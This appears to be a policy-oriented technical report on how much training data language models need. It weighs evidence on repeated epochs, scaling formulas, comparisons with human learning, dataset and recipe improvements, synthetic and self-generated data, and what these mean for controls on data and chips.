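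The larger run had a multiplier of 16, averaged over three multiple-choice tests of science and everyday physical knowledge. That figure is less reliable than the 12.9 for loss, because accuracy rises slowly with more text at this scale, so small differences in accuracy produce large differences in the multiplier. Going from 256 to 960 epochs raised the multiplier from 14.2 to 16, but it raised average accuracy by only 0.27 percentage points, less than the standard error on any one of the tests.

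### What a larger model can do by itself

A developer can also reduce its need for text by making its models bigger, without changing how they learn. The Chinchilla formula gives an upper limit on this reduction.

When a developer divides a fixed amount of computation in the best way between model size and text, the formula's size penalty, A/N^a, and data penalty, B/D^b, satisfy:

a × (size penalty) = b × (data penalty)

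With the original exponents, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, the size penalty is 0.82 times the data penalty, so their sum, the avoidable loss, is 1.82 times the data penalty. An infinitely large model has no size penalty, so it can reach the same loss with a data penalty 1.82 times as high. Because the data penalty falls only as D^−0.28, the model can use about 8.5 times less text (1.82^(1/0.28)).

The saving is the same whatever amount of text the developer starts with, and a good part of it comes early:

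| Model size, relative to the best use of computation | Reduction in text needed | Computation needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.8 times | 1.1 times |
| 10 times | 3.7 times | 2.7 times |
| 100 times | 6.0 times | 17 times |
| Unlimited | 8.5 times | Unlimited |

With the exponents from the corrected Chinchilla fit, about 0.35 and 0.37, the limit is 7 instead of 8.5. The calculation also assumes that the formula still holds for models far too large for their text, which overfit under ordinary training. The Stanford results suggest that strong regularization can keep larger models improving. The Stanford multiplier for unlimited size, 2.29, is lower than 8.5 partly because the baseline recipe already used several epochs and oversized models.

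A multiplier of 5 or 8 over an ordinary model is weak evidence of a better learning method, since a developer might get it from size alone. q0's model is 360 times larger than the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter would give for 100 million tokens. Size probably explains some of its multiplier of 12.9, although the models on the reference curve were also large for their text. A developer can get the saving from size only once, and after that needs methods for learning more from each token.

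### Whether the gains survive on large datasets

Commercial developers train on trillions of tokens, but the experiments above used at most a few billion. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, studied how the value of repetition changes with scale. They trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters on up to 30 billion fresh tokens, and estimated how many fresh tokens the repeated tokens were worth.

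In their formula, the benefit of repetition approaches a ceiling. However many epochs a developer runs, D fresh tokens never do the work of more than D × (1 + R\*), where:

ln R\* = 10.93 − 0.42 × ln(D/N) − 0.41 × ln N

For a model with 600 million parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, the right-hand side is 10.93 − 1.26 − 8.29, or 1.38. R\* is then 4.0, so repetition can make the text worth at most five times its actual size. The same calculation for other cases gives:

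| Parameters | Fresh tokens | Tokens per parameter | Most the text can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 20 | 5.0 times its size |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 20 | 2.5 times |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 1.6 times |
| 1.8 billion (as in q0) | 100 million | 0.06 | 31 times |

This largely explains why q0's gains were large while the formula predicts small ones for commercial models. The two exponents are almost equal, so model size nearly cancels out and the ceiling depends mostly on the amount of fresh text. Ten times as much text lowers R\* by about 60 percent. A developer with 100 million tokens can gain a lot by repeating them, while one with 10 trillion would get the equivalent of only about 25 percent more text. The 31 is a limit on repetition, not a forecast for q0, which stayed well below it.

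Paraphrasing the text with another model helps a large developer little in this analysis. Qin and colleagues found that paraphrases helped more than repetition for their smallest models but less for larger ones. By their formula, paraphrasing adds the equivalent of only about 3 percent more text for a model with 7 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. Their paraphrases came from a model with 1.7 billion parameters, so paraphrases from a stronger model might help more.

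The figures for 7 billion and 70 billion parameters are extrapolations, and the 70 billion figure is based on models less than a hundredth of that size. Even within the tested range, the 95 percent interval for the 0.42 is wide, from 0.15 to 0.71. If the formula holds for trillions of tokens, Villalobos and colleagues' estimate of the stock of usable text is too high, because it assumes a much larger benefit from repetition.

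Chai and Xiong found that repeated tokens became more valuable as the number of training tokens per parameter rose, the opposite of what Qin and colleagues found. A repeated token was worth half a fresh one after four or five epochs at 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs at 300. Chai and Xiong trained the same models on fresh text and measured the value of repetition directly from the results, while Qin and colleagues inferred it from a fitted formula. Where extra text barely changes the loss, a tiny error in such a formula causes a large error in the estimated number of tokens.

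The direct measurements are more convincing on this point, and they matter because developers train many small commercial models on hundreds of tokens per parameter. But Chai and Xiong used no weight decay, and their main comparison stopped at 361 million parameters. A rule fitted to one training recipe can be badly wrong for another. Their rule for a fixed text, extended to q0's ratio of text to parameters, would end training after about one epoch, yet even the ordinary ensemble that q0 was compared with trained each model for 32 epochs.

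There is strong evidence that a developer with spare computing power can make do with less text when text is scarce. The evidence is weaker for the largest training runs. If the Chinchilla formula holds at that scale, a bigger model should still need less text to reach the same performance, but it is unclear how much training for many epochs, or passes over the same text, would help.

### The price in computing power

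Training on 100 million tokens for 256 epochs means processing 25.6 billion tokens. With a multiplier of 12, an ordinary run would have processed 1.2 billion fresh ones. For models of equal size, the extra computation is the number of epochs divided by the multiplier:

- q0 at 256 epochs: 256/12, or about 21 times as much computation.
- q0 at 960 epochs: 960/12.9, or about 74 times as much.

The true amount of compute is probably higher. q0 runs each input through ten of its 30 layers five times, which amounts to 70 layers of work, and chain distillation also has to run the previous snapshot. The nanochat curve shows the best of three model sizes rather than another model with 1.8 billion parameters, so the division gives only a rough figure.

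The last part of the gain takes the most computation. Going from 256 to 960 epochs nearly quadrupled the computation and raised the multiplier by 8 percent. Better methods are reducing the computation needed for a given saving in data. The ordinary ensemble needed about 26 times as much computation for a multiplier of 10, while q0 reached the same loss with about 6 times as much by the same count, which doesn't include the extra computation q0 does per epoch.

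Whether controls on chips can reinforce controls on data depends on the amount of text. For a small dataset, the total computation is modest even after a 21-fold increase. Mandal and colleagues trained the main version of q0 on two machines with eight processors each, using well under 1 percent of the computation used to train Chinchilla. Limits aimed at large data centers would not stop someone from using this method to get more out of a small specialized dataset, so a government worried about that dataset would have to control the data itself.

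Chip controls would hinder a developer much more if it were trying to catch up with general-purpose models. Suppose again that a data control leaves it with 3 trillion of 12 trillion useful tokens, so that it needs a multiplier of 4. Repetition would give it only about 1.4 by the formula of Qin and colleagues. It could reach 4 by the Chinchilla formula if it trained a model about 12 times larger than its rival's, with roughly three times the computation. If the rival's model had 600 billion parameters, the developer would need one with more than 7 trillion. A government could make such a model very hard to build by limiting the developer's access to chips, and the data control would then stay effective for longer.

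Time can be a tighter limit than the number of chips. Min extrapolated that a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion unique tokens would need about 214 epochs to reach its best result. The run would use 6,144 Nvidia H100 processors, which a large developer could obtain, but it would last 22.6 years. Adding chips helps only up to a point, because each update has to wait for the previous one and larger batches bring back overfitting. In a simulation, eight times as many chips made training 3.75 times faster, and adding more brought no further gain.

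Min treats these numbers as illustrative, since the largest model in the experiments had 1.5 billion parameters. They also conflict sharply with the formula of Qin and colleagues, which implies that a second pass over the same 10 trillion tokens would capture nearly all the benefit of repetition. If Min's extrapolation is more accurate, a developer with many chips could keep improving its models on the same text for years, and chip controls would limit how fast they improved. If the formula of Qin and colleagues is more accurate, further passes would do little for any developer at that scale, and owners of fresh text would keep more of their bargaining power.

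Chip controls also mainly restrict whoever trains the model. A developer with the resources to train a large ensemble can distill it into a small model, as the Stanford team did, and publish that model for people who have neither the text nor the chips.

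## Whether AI progress has come from needing less data

The experiments on fixed datasets show what a developer could do if text were scarce. But text was plentiful for most of the past decade, and developers usually found it cheaper to add more than to extract more from the text they already had. The premise that a given capability requires less and less data therefore needs evidence from the systems developers actually built. The main challenge to this premise is Patel's view that progress has come mostly from more and better data.

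### How far models are from people

Patel's June 2026 essay, *The data black hole at the center of AI*, starts from the amount of data that models still need. Patel assumes that a person takes in 200 million tokens of language by adulthood. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens has processed roughly 50,000 times as much, and one trained on 100 trillion roughly 500,000 times as much.

Models still need a lot of data after pretraining. Patel estimates that each new skill takes at least hundreds of human experts, who write sample solutions, explain their reasoning and draw up grading criteria. Some of these skills are as narrow as turning old documents into polished Word files. In reinforcement learning, a model may attempt one task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might do a textbook problem once or twice.

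Patel disputes the common reply that evolution did the pretraining for people, because the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, far too little to store the terabytes of parameters in a frontier model. Evolution probably supplied a good way of learning, and each person still has to learn the content. The reply also doesn't explain why a model that has finished pretraining still needs something like a hundred teachers to learn an additional skill, such as another programming language, when an educated person does not.

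In *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, Samuel Knoche argues that most of the gap between people and deep learning comes from unfair comparisons, because people bring a great deal of knowledge to any new task. He cites an experiment in which Dubey and colleagues disguised the objects in a simple video game so that players couldn't recognize things like ladders and monsters. People took over 20 minutes to finish the disguised game, compared with under 2 minutes for the original. A learning program that played a smaller version was largely unaffected, because it had never relied on such knowledge.

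Knoche also points to differences in size and method. The brain has about 150 trillion synapses, while the computer in a current Tesla has room for about 32 billion parameters. If each synapse counts as one parameter, the driver's brain is more than a thousand times larger than the model that steers the car. As for method, the program EfficientZero V2 builds an internal model of a game, plans its moves with it and keeps relearning from old experience. After about two hours of play per game, it beat the human score on 15 of 26 Atari games.

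Model size alone cannot close a 50,000-fold gap, since by the Chinchilla formula even an infinitely large model would need only 8.5 times less text. Knoche's argument depends on several factors combined, and sensory experience is the one others dispute most.

### Does sensory experience explain the gap?

Knoche estimates that each eye sends the brain about 10 million bits of information a second. A child has been awake for about 200 million seconds by the age of twelve, so the two eyes together have sent about 2.4 × 10^15 bits, allowing for the overlap between them. A text dataset of 40 trillion tokens, at roughly 4 bits per token, contains a fifteenth as much information.

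Patel's figure for all sensory data, tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, is at least a thousand times lower than this. Neither number measures how much a child learns from what it sees. Knoche's estimate includes repetition, such as the view of a room that looks much the same from one minute to the next.

Blind and deaf people, whom Patel mentions, offer a more direct test. In a reply to Knoche, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes recalls that vision makes up more than 99 percent of the sensory data reaching the brain, yet deafblind people are about as capable as anyone else, except where the missing senses matter directly. The writer Gwern similarly argues in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that deaf and blind people do worse on language tasks but often reason normally about new problems.

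The strength of this argument depends on how much information the other senses carry. If vision accounts for 99 percent of the total, then by Knoche's figures a blind child receives only about 15 percent as much information as the text dataset contains. However, Knoche suggests that hearing, touch and the other senses might double the total, in which case a blind child would still receive far more than the dataset contains. Byrnes calls such calculations controversial and notes that a fair comparison would have to count the images that frontier models train on.

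Gwern considers another explanation, that children learn efficiently because they choose what to explore and ask about. In theory this could explain the whole gap, but Gwern finds that what children choose is not especially informative.

Byrnes disputes two more of Knoche's arguments. First, Byrnes agrees that thirty hours of driving lessons should not be compared on their own with years of Waymo data, but says that no known general-purpose program could spend the equivalent of 18 years playing in virtual worlds, reading and watching videos, and then learn to drive in thirty hours. Byrnes argues that if one existed, companies would have used it, because that would have been far easier than what they did. Knoche replies that such a model might be too big for a car, and gives a 60 percent chance that a much larger EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years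 of varied driving.

Second, Byrnes objects to counting imagined experience as a saving in data. A person pays little attention to the senses while replaying a memory, so the replay takes the place of new data instead of adding to it. Byrnes accepts that such techniques are useful to a developer with plenty of computing power and little data. A data control creates that situation, so the techniques matter here even if they explain little about the brain.

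The comparison with people makes it likely that much more efficient learning is possible. Determining whether developers have been getting closer to it requires comparing older AI systems with newer ones.

### Why falling costs are weak evidence

Developers can now reach a given level of ability with much less computing power than they needed a few years ago. In a review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho collected estimates of how fast the required computing power falls, which range from a factor of 1.1 to a factor of 300 per year. Ho's best guess is a factor of 10, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50.

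The computing power needed to train a model to a given level of performance can fall without the amount of data falling too. The Chinchilla result, for example, let developers get better performance from the same computing power by training smaller models on more text.

Ho and several colleagues tried to measure how much of the gain came from needing less data and how much from needing fewer parameters. Most of it appeared to come from needing less data. This is the most direct support for the premise in the historical record, but Ho calls it weak. The confidence intervals were very wide, and small changes in the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the result. The method also cannot show whether a model learned more from the same data or was trained on better data.

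Ho doubts that new algorithms alone could explain such fast progress. If efficiency improved 10 times a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier and has a fairly similar design. Ho thinks better data explains much of the difference, and credits the best version of this argument to the AI researcher Beren Millidge. Millidge observes that Alibaba's Qwen3 performs far better than Meta's Llama 2 despite having practically the same architecture and training setup, and he attributes this almost entirely to the data. He had no measurements, but proposed testing the idea by training old and new designs on old and new datasets with the same amount of computing power.

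### Old recipes on new data

Patel and J. Han published an experiment of this kind in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one openly published model recipe, meaning the architecture and training settings, and one public dataset. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The earliest dataset is OpenWebText, which contains pages that Reddit users had linked to, and the latest is UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered selection from the whole web.

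They trained models using combinations of recipes and datasets, with five budgets of computing power from 10^17 to 10^19 arithmetic operations. They tested all 49 combinations at one budget near the top of that range. They compared average scores on ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple-choice, rather than loss, because the lowest achievable loss differs between datasets. From these scores they calculated how much less computing power a newer recipe or dataset needed to match an older one.

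At the largest budget, better datasets cut the computing power needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes cut it by 3.7. These are gains in compute efficiency, but one can convert them roughly into data. If a developer shrinks the model and the dataset in proportion, as the Chinchilla result recommends, computing power falls with the square of the number of tokens. The saving in tokens is then the square root of the saving in computing power:

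| What improved from 2019 to 2025 | Reduction in computing power | Implied reduction in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Model recipes | 3.7 times | 1.9 times |
| Datasets | 12.0 times | 3.5 times |
| Both together | about 15 times | about 3.9 times |

The first row is the closest to sample efficiency in the strict sense. On this conversion, six years of better recipes halved the amount of text needed, an improvement of about 11 percent a year. In the earlier illustration, a developer with 3 trillion of 12 trillion useful tokens needed a multiplier of 4 to escape a data control. At 11 percent a year, reaching that multiplier would take about 13 years.

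The last row comes from Patel and Han's figure for both changes together, a gain of 1.57 times a year. Over six years this compounds to about 15, far less than the 44 obtained by multiplying 12.0 by 3.7, so the two gains overlap heavily in terms of computing power. Patel and Han describe them as mostly independent because simply adding a data effect to a recipe effect explains 88 percent of the variation in test scores. Both can be true because equal increases in score need not correspond to equal savings in computing power.

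The experiment is also very small, with a largest compute budget of about one sixty-thousandth of Chinchilla's. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with about 290 million parameters on fewer than 6 billion tokens. Even OpenWebText, with about 9 billion tokens, would have been large enough, so the gain from data reflects better text rather than more of it.

Patel and Han suspect that better data matters less for large models. A small model has to use its limited capacity on good text, while a large one can absorb a lot of poor text and still learn what is useful. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a developer of a large model would have to repeat it for dozens of epochs. Newer recipes, however, may matter more for large models, because many of them exist to keep very large training runs stable or affordable, and small experiments cannot measure those benefits.

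The choice of tests also affects the results. Models trained on the Pile, a dataset that includes patents, court opinions, scientific papers and code, scored worse than those trained on the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han attribute this to the tests, which mostly use ordinary English prose. A court archive could therefore be very valuable for a legal product but appear worthless on these tests. The experiment did not include synthetic data or demonstrations by paid experts. It also excluded reinforcement learning, which Patel and Han credit with many of the gains of the past two years. The results support Patel's view of pretraining up to 2025, but provide little evidence about the hundreds of experts per skill.

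Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), gives a similar split for nanochat, an open-source training project that matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. Training GPT-2 had cost about $43,000 seven years earlier. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving could be the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from code tuned to the hardware and 8 from better data. These factors are guesses, meant to check whether the overall account is plausible.

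### Improvements that depend on scale

Some methods save more as training runs get larger. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho and colleagues, estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues examined this estimate in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training small models with and without the period's main innovations. Most saved less than a factor of two, and all of those tested together saved less than a factor of ten.

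The exception was the Transformer, the design behind most current language models. Gundlach and colleagues compared it with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss, which takes larger training runs. Extrapolating to about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, where the trend for notable models stood in 2023, gives a factor of 352. The better balance between model size and text adds another factor of 3.7. Together, the Transformer and this better balance account for 88 percent, on a logarithmic scale, of the total factor of 3,360 from all innovations.

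The estimate extends the trend across about five orders of magnitude of computing power, and small errors in the trend's slope would change the result a lot. A commenter on the forum LessWrong also objects, in *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, that the experiments covered only six innovations when the field has produced more than forty. One of the paper's authors replied that many of these came after mid-2023, when the study period ends.

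If the result holds, small developers have gained much less from better algorithms than large developers have. For a developer with a budget of 10^16 operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total improvement of perhaps 20 times, less than the 32 times they expect from ten years of better hardware. The access effect would be weaker than the headline rates suggest, because a newcomer with little computing power does not get the full benefit of a published method.

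Gundlach and colleagues did not run experiments on data, but they cite a comparison of web datasets at 10 to 1,000 times Patel and Han's largest budget. Most older datasets in it were within a factor of three of one another, which is some evidence that the 12-fold gain shrinks at larger scales. However, the researchers who made the comparison claimed a tenfold gain for their own new dataset, and the comparison ended before the most heavily filtered datasets appeared.

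### What better data means for those who control it

If progress has come mainly from better data, owners of unusually good text should be able to charge more for it. The LessWrong commenter points out that Gopher, the 2021 model that Chinchilla later beat, matched two model families from 2023 on a test of everyday reasoning with about a tenth of the computing power. Byrnes suggests that the reason could be books, since Gopher's training data included about 2.1 terabytes of text from 4 million books, roughly 20 times as much book text as the others had. Better training methods could also explain the result, but if books were responsible, their owners had data that two years of public progress did not replace.

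The gain that Patel and Han measured depended much less on data owners. Most of their datasets are selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Researchers improved these selections by extracting the text more cleanly and training better filters, without new material from anyone. Because the filtered datasets are also public, a newcomer can benefit from years of selection by downloading a file. A control on new web text does little to stop this kind of progress.

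However, filtering can only find what the crawl already contains. Patel and Han describe filtering as using up a finite stock. Once developers have found most of the good text, further progress has to come from new writing, expert work, synthetic data or better learning methods. Owners of new material may then gain bargaining power.

Patel's account also offers some hope to governments that want to keep a particular capability scarce. If a model needs hundreds of experts to teach it a skill, a developer will find it hard to add that skill in secret. That protection would disappear if models could learn the skill from a few examples, as people do.

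### If AI researchers found a much better way to learn

Sample efficiency could improve suddenly even if it has improved slowly so far. The research organization Forethought makes this case in *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). Its argument runs as follows:

1. AI systems become as productive at AI research as a company's human researchers.
2. They then improve training software much faster than people could. This takes many experiments, but the experiments can all use the same data.
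3. One result is a learning method at least as sample-efficient as a person's. The brain shows that such a method is possible.
4. The method works on tasks beyond those used to develop it. A model trained on chess plays Go badly, but one learning method, AlphaZero, mastered both games.
5. Companies then need only about as much experience of each job as a person does. If 1,000 people in a job recorded their work for four months, they would supply more than 300 years of it.

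Forethought acknowledges that it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of language model training has improved so far. Its argument for the third step depends partly on other routes, such as better learning from material in a prompt, synthetic data and an entirely new kind of AI.

It also names two ways data could slow the process. First, today's models understand the Transformer because people have written millions of explanations of it and programs that use it. No such material exists for a technique that an AI system has just invented, so inefficient learners will understand it less well. Second, developers currently improve their data by drawing on human experts, and this source runs out once AI systems surpass them. Forethought would be surprised if these problems more than doubled the time the process takes.

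Forethought is more worried about scale-dependence, the possibility that new methods pay off only in ever larger training runs. In that case, faster research would not help much until companies had more chips. Forethought says this could very plausibly prevent an intelligence explosion, but counts it as a shortage of computing power, not of data. Gundlach and colleagues similarly conclude that limits on computing power could slow algorithmic progress. If so, chip controls might delay the discovery of a method that needs much less data, which would undermine data controls.

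Byrnes, by contrast, expects that an undiscovered method closer to the brain's would need so little computing power that a single gaming processor could train a system as capable as a person. Neither kind of control would then offer much protection. Knoche thinks training would take at least a thousand times more computing power than the best consumer processor provides.

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, raises a different objection, that the data needed for most tasks does not exist. The internet is full of writing about negotiation or running a company, but it contains few records of people doing these things step by step. Learning from such writing is like learning chess from commentary without seeing any games. A better learning method gets more out of the data a developer has, but it cannot help when the developer has none. Reed argues that simulations cannot fill the gap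 because they would have to predict how customers and rivals will behave. Reed concludes that organizations with records of real work have more power than they realize.

Forethought argues that AI companies will collect the missing records, though it takes seriously the possibility that the owners will refuse. AI vendors win business customers by promising never to train on customers' data. Forethought expects AI companies to offer very high prices, or to train a separate model that only the data's owner may use. It also expects that once one firm in an industry accepts, its competitors will find it hard to refuse. But it concedes that owners might not trust such promises, and that employees might resist training their own replacements.

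The process might be slow even if the owners were willing. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Reed considers what would happen if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work. Reed thinks the first attempt to train on the recordings would fail, developers would need time to learn how to use them, and such delays could add several years. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training tasks for AI developers, told Transformer that a shortage of top experts already limits the work.

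Opinion on the first step is shifting, but not all in one direction. Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026) that AI systems could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. This is compatible with the June essay, because automated researchers could make fast progress even if human researchers make slow progress. A month earlier, Lambert (2026) predicted in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* that AI would make experiments much easier to run without making models dramatically different in nature.

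If Forethought is right, a single discovery could make an effective data control useless. With a method a thousand times as efficient, the capability in the earlier illustration would take 12 billion tokens instead of 12 trillion. A control on public text would have to cover more than 99.9 percent of it to keep anyone out, and copies of that much text already exist all over the world. A manufacturer that had never released its production-line records would have a much more effective control, because the new method would still need some of them. The records would also be worth more to a developer who could learn the whole job from a few months of them.

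## Synthetic data as a substitute for human data

A developer denied access to ordinary text can try to make its own, although a manufacturer's production-line records are hard to replace. In rephrasing, a model rewrites an existing document, for example as questions and answers, so the information comes from that document. In generation, a model writes a new text from a keyword or an outline, using information it learned in training. With self-generated tasks, a model invents problems and a program checks the answers, so the checks add information that need not appear in any document.

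### Rephrased web text

In *Rephrasing the Web* (2024), Maini and colleagues had a language model rewrite web pages in styles such as Wikipedia's to improve pretraining. They suggested training on an even mixture of original and rephrased text.

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained over 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens. They started with unfiltered web text and used a model with 7 billion parameters to rephrase part of it. Models trained only on rephrased text learned no faster than models trained on the web text. On larger datasets, however, models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. In a finer search, the best share of rephrased text settled at about 30 percent.

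The developer still needs the pages that the model rewrites. Suppose a result takes 100 billion tokens of web text, and the mixture achieves it with 20 billion, of which about 13 billion are original and 7 billion rephrased. If the rephrased pages are about as long as their sources, the developer needs 20 billion tokens of human text in total.

The excluded developer in the earlier illustration needed a multiplier of 4, so a fivefold saving would be enough. But Kang and colleagues started from unfiltered text, so some of their gain probably comes from cleaning it up. This may also explain why their figure is so far above that of Qin and colleagues, whose formula makes paraphrases worth only about 3 percent more text for a 7-billion-parameter model. The choice of baseline also matters in *BeyondWeb* (2025), from the data company DatologyAI. A model trained up to 7.7 times faster on its rephrased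 data than on a standard web dataset, but only 2.7 times faster than on an existing synthetic one.

Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, used a stronger baseline, the carefully filtered web dataset DCLM. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens and averaged their scores on 12 tests. DCLM scored 13.77. The rephrased versions of another filtered dataset scored as follows:

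| Format of the rephrased text | Rephrased text only | Half rephrased, half original |
|---|---|---|
| Math problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Questions and answers | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

Only the math problems beat DCLM without any original text. Niklaus and colleagues caution that some of the gain may come from the rephrased text resembling the tests. For example, the table format greatly improved scores on a reading comprehension test but made models worse at predicting how everyday situations continue. The choice of tests may also explain why the best share of rephrased text was 60 to 80 percent in this study and only 30 percent in the earlier one. Kang and colleagues measured loss on many kinds of natural text, which penalizes a narrow style more than a set of questions does.

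Rephrasing can also turn poor text into a partial substitute for good text. When Niklaus and colleagues replaced half of a high-quality dataset with rephrased low-quality pages, the score rose from 11.82 to 12.99. Rephrasing high-quality pages gave 14.30, so good sources kept some of their advantage. *From Data to Device* (Gold, Schwirjow and colleagues, 2026) found that, in German, a model trained only on rephrased pages of middling quality did about as well as models trained on better originals. Owners of good text therefore have to compete with rephrased versions of lower-quality text.

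Rephrasing takes little compute and doesn't require a leading model. Niklaus and colleagues found little benefit in using models with more than about 1 billion parameters to rephrase text. They produced 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 processor-hours, or roughly six days on the 100 processors they used.

Developers already use synthetic text on a commercial scale, as the K2 Team did with its 10 trillion tokens. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens from a mixture of 20 trillion. DatologyAI made over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for the project, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web pages. If all of these tokens went into the mixture, they made up about 40 percent of it.

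### Text generated from a model's own knowledge

Kang and colleagues also had a model write textbook chapters on topics suggested by keywords from the web. Models trained only on these chapters had a clearly higher loss than models trained on web text. When textbooks made up one-third of the training mixture, the loss fell below that of models trained only on web text after about 20 billion tokens, but this did not happen when they made up two-thirds.

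*It's All Training* (2026), by the company PleIAs and several universities, describes a fully synthetic dataset called SYNTH that stays closer to human sources. SYNTH starts from 58,698 Wikipedia articles, or about 80 million tokens. One model writes many questions about each passage, varying the language, difficulty and style. A second model receives each question with its passage and a related passage, then writes the reasoning and an answer. About a fifth of the questions call for a refusal, a correction or an expression of doubt, so that models trained on the data learn not to answer everything. With other exercises, such as arithmetic and editing, the dataset has almost 80 billion tokens, about a thousand times as many as the source text.

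The researchers trained a model with 594 million parameters on 158 billion tokens of this data, or about two passes through it. The model came within 5 percentage points of a similarly sized Qwen3 model on multiple-choice tests and within 1 point on open-ended ones, although Qwen3 had trained on about 230 times as many tokens. The researchers also trained models of the same design on Wikipedia text and on educational documents, then taught them to answer questions. Those models still scored 11 to 17 points lower than the SYNTH model.

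Niklaus and colleagues got a much worse result from SYNTH, which scored 10.03 in their tests against DCLM's 13.77. They asked models to complete plain text after a few examples, while SYNTH consists largely of questions, reasoning and answers, so the test format probably influenced both results. SYNTH's token savings are therefore clearest for models that answer questions.

SYNTH also depends on more human text than its 80 million source tokens. It was generated by two versions of Google's Gemma 3, adapted with examples from a leading model. Gemma 3 and the leading model were both trained on far larger datasets. A developer without access to such models could not reproduce SYNTH from Wikipedia.

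### Problems that a program can check

In programming and mathematics, a model can practice on problems that nobody wrote. *Absolute Zero* (2025) describes a system that does this with short programs:

1. A pretrained language model writes a program and an input for it.
2. A computer runs the program. It rejects programs that crash, use unsafe operations or give different results on different runs, and it records the output of the rest.
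3. The model practices predicting the output, finding an input that gives a certain output, and writing a program that fits a set of inputs and outputs.
4. The computer checks the answers, and the model learns from the results through reinforcement learning. It then proposes new tasks.

The "zero" in the name means that the method uses no human-written tasks. The model has already learned language and programming from human text, so the method replaces the experts who write exercises but not the pretraining data.

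*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, reports that self-improving systems fail by default unless they control which tasks enter the training set and tie the reward to something real. A program's output provides such a tie. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) report on a mathematical model with 7 billion parameters that trained without one, on answers it had labeled itself. Its average score rose from 45.3 to 50.6 in three rounds, but further rounds added little or lowered the score. They attribute this to accumulated errors in the labels.

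A small set of human examples can also make the tasks that models write much more varied. Yu and colleagues had several models write 1,000 tasks each without examples, and measured how many clearly different kinds of task each model produced. The best result was the equivalent of 12 kinds. With 175 sample tasks from an existing collection, the best method reached the equivalent of 29.

No program can check essays, business plans or scientific hypotheses, so developers often use another model to judge them. Yu and colleagues tested nine such judges on 150 cases in which length, formatting or a confident tone could mislead them. No judge averaged more than 54 percent correct without written grading criteria, but with them the judges averaged 64 to 84 percent.

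Some newer systems try to do without human criteria as well. *SCOPE* (2026) reports gains on open-ended tasks when a model writes the criteria for a good answer to each task and grades answers against them. *G-Zero* (2026) uses only signals from within the model. These results weaken the claim that self-generated tasks work only where a program can check the answer. But a judge cannot reliably reward work it doesn't understand, so a model judge is less likely than a program to help a model improve far beyond its current ability.

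### Learning from sequences without human text

In November, Xinhua's *Study finds AI can learn without real-world data* (2026) reported on *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Tel Aviv University and Stanford. The researchers started with two untrained models, a generator and a learner. The generator writes short programs in a very simple programming language, and each program produces a sequence of numbers when run. The learner trains to predict the next number in each sequence.

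To get useful sequences, Cowsik and colleagues reward the generator for those that would change the learner's parameters in similar directions to its recent training. Rewarding difficulty instead would fail, because random numbers are hard to predict but contain nothing to learn. Random numbers mostly change the parameters in unrelated directions, and a sequence that the learner has mastered barely changes them.

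The learner got better at predicting text, images, music and speech with more computing power, although it had trained on none of them. The generator found programs for patterns such as the Fibonacci sequence within 512 rounds of training. The researchers estimated that choosing programs at random would have taken more than 53,000 rounds.

To explain the results, Cowsik and colleagues split the data penalty in the Chinchilla formula in two:

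L = E + A/N^a + B/D_c^b + C/D_u^g

D_c is the amount of information about the particular world that produced the data, such as names and events. D_u is the amount of general structure, such as repetition and nesting, found in many kinds of data. Training on the generator's sequences increases D_u and reduces the last term, but it adds nothing to D_c, so the penalty for missing facts remains however long training lasts. Cowsik and colleagues state that facts must come from interaction with the world, and they do not present the method as a replacement for natural data.

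Loss fell as computing power increased, at about the same rate as in training on natural data, which suggests that general structure is an important part of what models learn from text. But the losses themselves may still have differed, and the models had fewer than 25 million parameters. The researchers also used some natural data to choose the training settings. A hand-designed set of grammar-like sequences worked better than the generator for text and code, but worse for images and sound.

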